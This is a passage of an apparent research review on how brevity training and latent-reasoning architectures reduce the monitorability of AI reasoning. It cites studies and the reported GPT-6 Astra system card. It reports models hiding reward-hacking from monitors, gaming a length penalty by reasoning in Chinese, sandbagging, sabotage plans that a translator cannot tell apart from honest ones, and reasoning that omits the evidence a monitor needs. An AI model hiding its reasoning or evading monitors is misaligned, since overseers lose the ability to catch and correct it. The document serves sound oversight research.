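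Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting. The combinations covered three models, each trained with two methods at one setting and a third method at three targets. In most of the 11, the main cause was that the trained models answered less consistently, so no explanation, however good, would have let a reader predict their answers. For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for almost none of the others, and its reasoning identified glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in a quarter of its responses about patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still identified glucose as the most important factor, but glucose no longer determined its answers. Across the 15 combinations, changes in faithfulness correlated strongly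 with changes in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

The results for Qwen3-4B show how differently the three methods behave. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the last column comes from the prediction tasks:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Reasoning tokens on MATH-500 | Faithfulness (NSG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 5,497 | 32.7% |
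| Hard cut-off at 4,000 | 93% | 1,061 | 29.0% |
| Shorter than other attempts | 90% | 893 | 23.0% |
| Target of 3,000 | 87% | 2,474 | 26.4% |
| Target of 1,000 | 75% | 752 | 24.3% |
| Target of 512 | 69% | 436 | 24.6% |

The models with the two smaller targets got much worse at mathematics. A developer that wanted to save money wouldn't release either of them, so the damage to them is a poor guide to what commercial pressure would produce. L1 also seems to have failed to control length on Olmo3-7B. When asked for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the model produced an average of 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens on the same mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 92% to about 70% in each case. Eight of the 11 falls in faithfulness come from L1. The hard cut-off and the group comparison lowered faithfulness in only three of their six combinations.

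The third row of the table is more worrying. The group-comparison penalty cut the reasoning by more than 80% on these problems and slightly raised accuracy, but faithfulness fell by almost ten points. A developer that checked only accuracy and cost would have considered this a success. On Qwen3-8B, however, the same penalty raised faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1% while cutting the reasoning on the prediction tasks by 65%. The loss of faithfulness isn't inevitable, but nobody could have told from the benchmark scores which of the two models had become less faithful.

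Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare each trained model with the original, so some of the change could come from the extra mathematics training rather than the length reward. Their comparison between the three rewards doesn't have this problem, because the rest of the training was the same.

### What could reconcile the conflicting results

Earlier experiments cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues also had conflicting results. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though their models learned to cheat the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese text has no spaces for a word counter to count. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length.

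Xiong and colleagues even found an effect in the opposite direction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the same mathematics problems with three different limits on the length of its responses. A tighter limit gave higher monitorability:

| Limit during training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
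| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Models trained with looser length limits gave slightly better answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model allowed to write more learns to digress and repeat itself, which makes its reasoning harder to follow.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. But as Xiong and colleagues point out, OpenAI varied how long a model could think when answering a question, whereas their own study varied the limit during training. A given model could well reveal more when it thinks for longer, even if training with a generous limit produces a model whose reasoning is harder to read. A developer choosing an effort setting can therefore draw a different lesson from these results than one designing a training run.

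How much a developer compresses the reasoning probably matters most. In most of the experiments with planted hints, removing a third or half of the text did little harm to monitoring, and the clear failures came when a model lost most of its original reasoning. This fits the idea that long reasoning contains a lot of repetition, which a mild penalty removes first. No experiment has established how much can be removed before useful reasoning is lost, and the amount probably varies by model.

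The type of penalty affects faithfulness separately from the penalty's strength. Qwen3-4B trained with a 3,000-token target wrote almost as much as the original model on a set of general exam questions (2,032 tokens compared with 2,221), but its faithfulness on the prediction tasks still fell by six points. With the hard cut-off, it wrote only 671 tokens on the same exam questions, and its faithfulness fell by less than four points.

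The task matters because some influences are easier to admit than others. A model can reveal sycophancy in half a sentence about what Greg believes, and it needs that information anyway to tailor its answer. A medical hint has to share space with a page of clinical argument that looks complete without it.

Finally, different tests can give different results for the same model. Qwen3-8B with the 512-token target was about as faithful as the original model on the prediction tasks. Its score stayed within 0.08 of the original's in the sycophancy test but fell by more than 0.2 with the medical hints. A study that ran only one of these tests could have concluded that heavy compression was harmless or that it was damaging, depending on the test.

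Length may not be the strongest influence on these scores. Xiong and colleagues found that training on instructions with checkable constraints made models easier to monitor. They first trained models on a mixture of mathematics, code and science, and then on such instructions alone. The best average score rose from 0.42 to 0.57 for the small DeepSeek model and from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B. Both increases are larger than the 0.07 difference between the tightest and loosest length limits. The difficulty of the training problems also affected scores, which averaged 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones.

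Xiong and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the hint test. Models that scored well on it attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and attended less to their reasoning when giving the final answer. A model that attends closely to its prompt might be good at mentioning hints without relying more on its written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues call this risk a "false sense of monitorability", and it applies to every study that plants its evidence in the prompt.

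### Refusals and other behaviour

A brevity reward can also change what a model does, whether or not a monitor can see it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested compressed models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests, questions with no answer in the supplied text, and exam questions in 29 languages. Some of their results for Qwen3-8B:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Reasoning tokens on those requests | Multilingual accuracy | Admits the text has no answer |
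|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 682 | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 553 | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| Told to "Be concise." | 63.0% | 880 | 69.0% | 73.4% |

L1 made the model less safe but improved its results on both of the other tests. The ten-point drop in safety amounts to 40 of the 400 harmful requests. In a separate test, the L1 model also completed more of the harmful multi-step tasks, 61.7% compared with 55.5%.

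Zeng and colleagues suggest that training for brevity may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or that shorter reasoning may leave the model less room to reconsider a harmful request. The table gives some evidence against a simple version of the second explanation. TokenSkip, which removes tokens without retraining the model, produced shorter reasoning than L1 on the harmful requests and lost only 3.5 points. The instruction to be concise made the reasoning on those requests longer, but the model still refused less often.

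They also trained a version of the model on pairs of responses in which the better response was also shorter. Its reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems was 19.3% shorter with about the same accuracy, but its rate of safe responses fell by 3.8 points. On another 8-billion-parameter model, the same training raised the rate of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. The method didn't reliably save tokens, since Qwen3-8B wrote about 5% more than before on the harder AIME problems.

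These tests all measure what the model does, not monitorability, which depends on what its reasoning reveals. But the behavior they measure affects how much a monitor has to catch. If brevity training makes a model comply with more harmful requests and also makes its reasoning less informative, checking only one of these effects would underestimate the damage.

### Restoring what compression removes

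A developer that has already compressed a model's reasoning may be able to restore some of what the model lost. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model far larger than the others in these experiments. They first trained the model to reason more briefly on graduate-level science questions, using the penalty that Li and colleagues want to make a standard phase of training. This cut its reasoning on a related set of questions from about 71 sentences to 24.

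The researchers had another OpenAI model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. They then multiplied the two ratings and took the square root. The average of this combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on the science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME. By this measure, the losses were modest for a model that had dropped two-thirds of its sentences.

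The repair is a second round of training with a different reward. It favours reasoning that helps to predict the output. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. In the formula below, $p_{ik}$ is the probability of output $i$ after chain $k$, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own chain with how likely it is on average after all of them:

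$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \cdots + p_{in})/n}$$

For example, if a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35)$, or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, so generic reasoning that could precede any answer goes unrewarded. The training focuses on the least informative three-quarters of the chains so that the model can't raise its average by improving only text that was already clear.

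A model could exploit this reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings that make its reasoning highly predictive. To keep the phrases' meanings roughly as they were, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if its output after a given chain of thought differs too much from what it would have produced before the repair.

The repair recovered 56.3% of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80.2% of the saving in tokens. It recovered less of the rating on material further from the training questions. On a broad set of exam questions, it recovered 42.4% of the loss and kept 82.2% of the saving, and on AIME it recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Accuracy on those two sets stayed the same or improved.

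This is one of the few available estimates of a monitorability tax, and it is fairly low. If the same proportions held for the illustrative bill in the previous section, the developer would give up about a fifth of its $600,000 daily saving, or $120,000, and regain a little over half of the lost rating. The tax may be higher for a model whose reasoning has not been compressed. When Anwar and colleagues applied the same training to the original GPT-OSS-120B, its reasoning on the science questions grew from about 71 sentences to between 81 and 115, depending on how much change they allowed.

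A better rating doesn't guarantee that a monitor catches more misconduct, and the compression experiment didn't test whether it does. Anwar and colleagues did test this, on a model that had become hard to monitor for a different reason. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat on coding problems and to hide the cheating from a monitor, which then caught only 1.4% of the cheats. After the repair, the monitor caught 37.4% and falsely flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. The model also cheated in 26.6% of cases, down from 86.3%. Much of the benefit therefore came from less cheating rather than from more open reasoning about it, and the monitor still missed most of the cheats that remained.

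### How far small models can speak for large ones

These experiments are good evidence that training can remove more than half of a model's reasoning without making a monitor much less effective, and that it can also make reasoning less faithful while accuracy holds up. Both are probably possible in frontier models too, because developers also train them with rewards that depend mainly on results.

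These experiments on small models are weak evidence about how much harm to expect in larger ones. The effects don't carry over reliably even among small models. When Zeng and colleagues tested L1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its safety hardly changed, but its score for admitting that a text contained no answer fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. On Qwen3-8B the same method did the reverse. If going from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters can change which property suffers, we have little basis for predicting what happens in a model many times larger with a different training history.

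The training was also light by a frontier developer's standards. Lewis-Lim and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones on about two thousand problems. A frontier developer can train for far longer on many kinds of tasks, which gives a length penalty more opportunity to change how the model reasons. It can also try many penalties and, if it measures the damage each one does, keep the least harmful.

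Most of the tests also depend on a model's habit of thinking aloud, since it doesn't have to write that a colleague's opinion swayed it. Overseers worry more about an agent that spends hours on a task and has to plan its misconduct in its written reasoning. A length penalty might do less harm there because the agent needs to write the plan down, or it might do more harm because a long task gives the agent more chances to leave something out. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing this with SHADE-Arena, a set of long agent tasks with hidden harmful objectives, but in preliminary trials even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to be evaluated.

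## Architectures that reason without words, and what they cost to run

Length penalties don't change a model's architecture, so whatever reasoning remains is still in text. A different architecture could let a model do much of its reasoning without writing anything. Researchers have built models like this since 2024, most of them small. According to the published figures, skipping the text often doesn't make a model cheaper to run.

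### How an internal state becomes a token

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer adjusts in turn. After the top layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random from them. It then looks up a stored list of numbers for that token and feeds the list into the bottom layer to start the next pass. The stored list is the same every time the token appears, whatever the model was computing when it drew the token.

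*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model called Huginn. Each token it produces is one of 65,536 and so carries at most 16 bits, while its hidden state is 5,280 numbers of 16 bits each, or 84,480 bits. Much of the hidden state is probably redundant, so reducing it to a token loses less information than the ratio of 5,280 to 1 suggests. But if the hidden state represents two possible approaches to a problem, only the sampled token goes back to the bottom layer.

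The model also keeps intermediate results from each layer in a cache, where later tokens can use them. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that only layers above the one that produced a result can use it, so layer 61 can use a result from layer 60, but layer 1 never can.

### Feeding the hidden state back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut. Instead of choosing a token at each reasoning step, the model feeds the hidden state from its top layer directly back in as the next input. Special markers start and end this mode, and the model produces no words in between.

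Ordinary text contains no hidden states to learn from, so Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and gradually replaced the steps with hidden states. For school mathematics, they replaced the first step with two hidden states, then the first two steps with four, and so on until no written reasoning remained. A model trained without this gradual schedule did no better than one that answered immediately.

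They tested the method on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The logic puzzles in the table require the model to find a path through a web of invented categories:

| Training method | School maths: accuracy | Tokens or states | Logic puzzles: accuracy | Tokens or states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Gradual schedule, no states fed back | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
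| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

Coconut needed about a third as many steps as written reasoning on both tasks, but scored almost nine points lower in mathematics. Hao and colleagues think it succeeded on the puzzles because it can keep several paths open. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one hidden state had a probability of 0.33, but after the next, the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), choosing a token commits the model to one path, which allows precise calculation but makes an early mistake more damaging.

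The third row of the table weakens this explanation. A model that went through the same gradual training but never received a hidden state scored 95.5% on the puzzles, so most of the improvement there came from the gradual training. The hidden states made a clearer difference in mathematics, where they raised accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%.

Wang and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, built a model that still generates text one token at a time but combines each token with the previous hidden state before the next pass. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token. After instruction tuning, a version with a billion parameters got 70.7% on school mathematics and 49.0% on competition problems, compared with 68.4% and 46.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same 400 billion tokens.

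A monitor of this model would still have plenty of text to read, but the text would not show what the model had passed through the second channel. That channel should also let the model write less, and it often did before instruction tuning. The effect weakened afterward, perhaps because the tuning examples came from models that had to write everything out.

### Running the same layers again

Huginn takes a different approach, known as recurrent depth. It has two layers that read the input, four that it runs repeatedly and two that produce the token. With $r$ repetitions, or loops, each token passes through

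$$2 + 4r + 2$$

layers, which comes to 132 for 32 loops, although the model stores only eight. The repeated layers receive the original input again on every loop, which keeps the calculation stable. Models of this kind are also called looped transformers.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. It solved none of a set of school mathematics problems with one loop, but 34.8% with 32 loops under strict marking. It still wrote out its working in this test, so the loops added to the written reasoning rather than replacing it. On an easier test of common sense, it came close to its best score with only eight loops.

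Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the middle layers only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of the mathematics problems, while the looped model solved 9.0%. This shows that the looped model learned to use its loops. It doesn't show that looping is an efficient use of computation, because the looped model used far more computation on every token.

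### Opaque serial depth

Both kinds of architecture let a model do more work between one readable token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through something readable. Each step combines at most two numbers, and steps that can run in parallel count as one. Adding 8,192 numbers therefore has a depth of 13, because the numbers can be added in pairs and each round halves how many remain.

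Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \times \bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. Take a model with 100 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so the model has a depth of 8,600. The same formula gives the depth of two variants:

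| Design | Layers between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once | 100 | 8,600 |
| The same layers, looped twice | 200 | 17,200 |
| Hidden state passed along for 1,000 steps | 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

Looping a 100-layer model twice gives it the same depth as an ordinary 200-layer model. It still has to produce a readable token after every 200 layers, so it must still write out intermediate results when a problem needs many thousands of layers in sequence. A developer could even loop a 50-layer model twice, which would give the original depth of 100 layers.

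Passing the hidden state from one step to the next removes that limit. An ordinary model also runs its 100 layers 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens, but a monitor can read those tokens, whereas a model that passes its hidden state along produces none to read during its reasoning. Its depth also grows with the number of steps, so reasoning for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 would make it ten times deeper with no change to the design.

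"Modest" is relative, though, because depth has grown so slowly that Sheffield and colleagues equate a doubling with years of ordinary scaling. They found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. Depth also depends on the number of loops, and a model that looped 1,000 times before each token would be as deep as the one in the last row.

The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, revises a block of text over several rounds and passes some internal numbers from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't read those numbers, and 1.1 times if they can.

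Sheffield and colleagues settle such cases by counting text as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, with no new symbols added and no retraining to treat the words as a code for something else. Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable after reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish or an aggressive length penalty has shortened it. The rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the resulting text.

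The rule also explains why two seemingly conflicting claims about the model that feeds back both a token and a hidden state are both correct. Wang and colleagues count all the steps, and point out that the model runs no more layers in sequence than an ordinary model writing the same text. Sheffield and colleagues count only the steps that can bypass the text, and they give the model a high opaque depth because the hidden state can carry information forward continuously without passing through the tokens.

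### What looping costs per token

A loop saves storage, not computation, because running four layers twice takes as much arithmetic as running eight layers once. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compare two ways of using loops. A developer can keep the total depth the same and store fewer layers, or keep all the layers and run them more often. They calculated the cost of each for models that would fit on one 80-gigabyte chip:

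| Model | Parameters | Layers run per token | Billion operations per token | Cache per conversation | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,136 million | 20 | 3.13 | 0.71 GB | 105 |
| Four loops, same depth | 464 million | 20 | 3.20 | 0.71 GB | 107 |
| Four loops, same parameters | 1,146 million | 68 | 10.37 | 2.42 GB | 31 |

These figures are for conversations of about 4,000 tokens. The model in the middle row needs less than half the memory for its parameters, which would help on a phone, but it doesn't reduce computation. The model in the last row costs over three times as much per token and serves less than a third as many conversations, because the chip has to store results from every loop.

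Larger looped models show the same pattern. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have up to 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the larger Ouro model with four loops uses 2.63 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-4B, although it has fewer parameters. Loops also take time because each one adds another full pass through the shared layers before the next token can appear, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes.

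Geiping and colleagues reduced Huginn's computation by letting it stop looping once another loop barely changed its prediction. Its score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10. They also reduced its memory use by letting later loops overwrite the cached results of earlier ones. With room for only four loops' results, it scored 5.86 on the same test.

The second method, which a developer could adopt purely to save memory, makes the model's reasoning harder to oversee. If loops share a cache, an early loop on one token can use what a late loop produced for the previous token, so the hidden calculation can continue from token to token without passing through the text. Sheffield and colleagues count the model's depth as growing with every token it writes, which takes it out of the modest category.

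### When fewer tokens could pay for the loops

A looped model can cost more per token and still cost less per answer if it writes much less. If each token takes $c$ times as much computation, the model saves money only when it needs fewer than $1/c$ as many tokens. (Longer texts also cost more per token, which helps the model that writes less.)

Suppose the ordinary model in the table needs 16,000 tokens to solve a problem, and running its layers four times reduces this to 4,000. By Schwethelm and colleagues' figures, the looped model would use about 40% less computation and slightly less cache (2.42 gigabytes instead of 2.85). It would also run about 15% fewer layers in sequence, so the answer would probably arrive sooner. If looping reduced the text only to 8,000 tokens, the looped model would use about 35% more computation than the ordinary one and take longer.

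The important unknown is whether looping shortens reasoning that much. The best evidence for looping is about accuracy. On the 2026 AIME problems, the Ouro model got 26.7% right, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3-4B. If both wrote the same number of tokens, Ouro would have needed only about a third as much computation per correct answer, despite using more per token. But the two models had different reinforcement learning, and Ouro's training rewarded its internal steps as well as its answers, so looping may not explain the whole difference. The published multiple is also per token, and a developer needs to know the cost per solved problem.

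Coconut gives more direct evidence that latent reasoning can take fewer steps. Producing a hidden state takes about as much computation as producing a token, so using a third as many steps saves computation. However, the model lost accuracy on mathematics, and on the logic puzzles the version without hidden states used even less computation and did nearly as well. Wang and colleagues' design has the lowest running cost because it adds almost no computation per token, but its clearest benefit so far is better answers rather than shorter ones.

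### Training costs

Schwethelm and colleagues estimated how much a loop is worth by training 116 models with up to eight loops. They summarised the results as an effective number of parameters:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46} \times N_{\text{looped}}$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, and $N_{\text{looped}}$ is the number it uses $r$ times. If the exponent were 1, running one block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks. With an exponent of 0.46, it is only as good as having about 1.9. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

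The exponent depends on how the model is designed and trained. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers improved how information flows between loops, and fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut that trains only the later loops fully. It is also based on how well a model predicts text, so it may understate how much loops help with reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models knew fewer facts than ordinary models with the same training budget but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. In their own experiments, looped and ordinary models showed no consistent difference on reasoning.

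Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. By the usual estimate, which multiplies parameters by tokens, that is close to the computation used for OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo-2 solved 61.9% of the school mathematics problems, compared with Huginn's 34.8%. OLMo-2 also had better data and a more polished training run, so the gap is weak evidence about looping itself, but it does show that a similar amount of computation can train an ordinary model that solves more of these problems.

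Feeding hidden states back into a model prevents ordinary parallel training. Coconut needs a separate pass for each hidden state, one after another. Wang and colleagues avoided most of these sequential passes by training normally for three-quarters of the run, then processing each text two or three times in parallel and moving the hidden states along one position each time. Their method used 1.28 to 1.5 times as much total computation as ordinary training.

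### Attempts to read hidden states

Latent reasoning would be less of a threat to monitoring if overseers could translate hidden states into words. The simplest method is to check which token a hidden state would have produced. Hao and colleagues tried this on a mathematics problem and found that the first hidden state often corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used probes to find meaningful directions in the hidden states. Pushing the states along them improved the model's answers without retraining, which suggests that the model uses these directions.

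*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) presents a model that reasons in compressed symbols derived from written solutions. The design includes a separate decoder that translates the symbols back into sentences. In the published examples, the decoder got the mathematics right but some details wrong, writing "Ethan" for "Eliza" and "miles" for "meters". The paper describes these errors as trivial, which they are in a school mathematics problem, but a monitor checking who will receive a payment needs the right name. The errors also show that the decoder fills gaps with plausible guesses, and a reader can't tell which words are guesses.

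Intentions may be harder to recover from hidden states than arithmetic. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post, considers a translator trained to guess which prompt produced a hidden state. Suppose a user asks for secure code. A plan to write it honestly and a plan to sabotage it would both come from that request, so the translator would give the same harmless translation for both. The post also points out that hidden states are most useful when they hold something a single token can't, and that reading them as tokens leaves this out.

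Several groups are working on better methods. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) looks for signs of misaligned reasoning in models that use continuous thoughts. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) first examines whether a model needs its hidden states, which is sensible given how well GPT-2 solved the logic puzzles without them. Natural language autoencoders use a retrained copy of a model to describe the original's internal states in ordinary prose.

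Sheffield and colleagues doubt that any such method will fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect these methods to work less well as models grow. They also warn that a description trained hard enough to capture every detail of a hidden state could become a code that only looks like English. For now, researchers can recover some of the content of short calculations in small models, which helps in studying those models but is far from enough to catch one that is planning to cheat.

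### From research models to commercial ones

We can't infer from these experiments what latent reasoning would cost a leading developer. GPT-2's written solutions to the mathematics problems averaged 25 tokens, while a commercial model may write thousands. A method that replaces three or four short steps could fail on a long task, or it could save more. The largest looped model in Schwethelm and colleagues' study still used a tiny fraction of the computation in a commercial training run. Fairly small changes to the method also changed their exponent a lot, and a developer with more money and engineers might find a better method.

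Reinforcement learning is another important gap, because it is how commercial models learn to reason at length. The training often has to recalculate how likely the model was to write each attempt. A model that feeds back hidden states would have to replay the attempt one token at a time. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel passes closely approximated this replay on four mathematics solutions, giving the same next token 99.88% of the time. They have not yet tried the method in reinforcement learning.

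Small models also don't show how well people could read the hidden states of large ones. When a model solves school mathematics problems, researchers can check a decoder's output against written solutions, but nobody has a comparable record of a commercial model's reasoning halfway through a day-long task.

Developers may know more than they have published. *What is neuralese?* relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra reuses some of its layers, and Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose the opaque serial depth of their models. Without this disclosure, outsiders must judge a commercial model's hidden reasoning mainly from what it can do when it can't write out its steps.

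## What tests of released AI models show

Testers can learn much about a commercial model without knowing its architecture. If the developer gives them access, they can read the model's written reasoning. They can also stop the model from writing any reasoning and see which problems it still solves. The main worry from such tests in 2025 was gibberish in some models' reasoning, but in 2026 it is that the strongest models sometimes write too little for a monitor to use.

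### Gibberish in open models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared the legibility of 14 models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters while reasoning, but their final answers were clear. Claude models wrote much more legible reasoning. Among models trained in the same way, the larger ones tended to write reasoning that was harder to read.

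Reasoning also became less legible as questions got harder. This is bad for oversight because models are most likely to need to write out their steps on hard questions.

To test whether the gibberish helped the models answer, the study cut the reasoning off at a set level of legibility and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the models were evidently using something in the deleted text, though the strange words themselves may have meant nothing. He and colleagues also saw large drops when they erased models' chains of thought. The 2025 study discusses several possible explanations for the gibberish, including hidden codes, leftover tokens that no longer do anything, and side effects of training.

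Cost is an unlikely explanation for the illegible reasoning. A meaningless token costs as much as a clear one, and DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 has no length penalty. R1's reasoning was often illegible even though its training included a reward for keeping to one language. The study suggests that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. That can't be the full explanation, since Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its training for outsiders to say what it did differently.

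### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, meaning it ran some of its layers more than once before producing each token. Fortune (2026) reported that the method was commercially appealing because it could reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. But repeating layers increases the computation needed for each token, so any saving would have to come from a smaller model or from shorter text. Shorter text would also leave a monitor with less to read.

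The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, responded to the report with a post titled *Red Alert*. OpenAI released Astra the next day, and the debate shifted from its design to its abilities. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research: "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head." Greenblatt called this extremely concerning. The same ability would be just as concerning in a model without loops, because a monitor can't read steps that the model never writes.

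Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that figure covers all the computation the model can do between one readable token and the next, it rules out the most worrying designs, in which a model passes its hidden state along for thousands of steps. Astra would then be comparable to an ordinary model that runs all its layers twice.

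The reply leaves two gaps. Pachocki may have been counting only the layers each token passes through, which would miss any hidden calculation that continues from token to token through a shared cache. Also, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and if the models between it and Astra were shallower, the increase over Astra's immediate predecessor could be more than twofold. Even a doubling is large by Sheffield and colleagues' reckoning.

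Pachocki also warned against a "race into unmonitorability", according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web. Greenblatt and Pachocki were on the same side a year earlier, when both helped write the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models were.

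Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) published a longer account, *An Alien Mind*. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave outside training, but concedes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He gives three causes.

One cause is that models no longer reason in isolation. OpenAI tries not to grade the reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. But current models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and with calls to software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Another cause is that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

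### What the system card measured

Astra's system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, contains the measurements behind these statements. OpenAI ran three kinds of monitor on its tests and scored each by the share of misbehaviour it caught. One read the task and the chain of thought, another read the task and the model's actions, and a third read everything.

The monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less of Astra's misbehaviour than it had caught with earlier models. The one that read only actions did better than before. OpenAI's own monitoring uses the third kind, so the decline affects one source of evidence in a system that has two. (Some misbehaviour leaves little trace in actions. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, its actions may look like an honest failure.)

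The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the system card's explanation that Astra often produced "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", and that more of its chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. On some tests Astra was about as easy to monitor as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the largest drops in monitorability came in tests involving destructive actions, hidden harmful objectives and health questions.

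Astra's problem differs from R1's. The evidence was more often missing than garbled, and a legibility score wouldn't detect missing evidence. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

The system card also reports a sharp rise in controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to leave out a certain subject. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. High controllability weakens the argument that a model couldn't hide anything if it tried, though it doesn't mean that a model hides anything in normal use.

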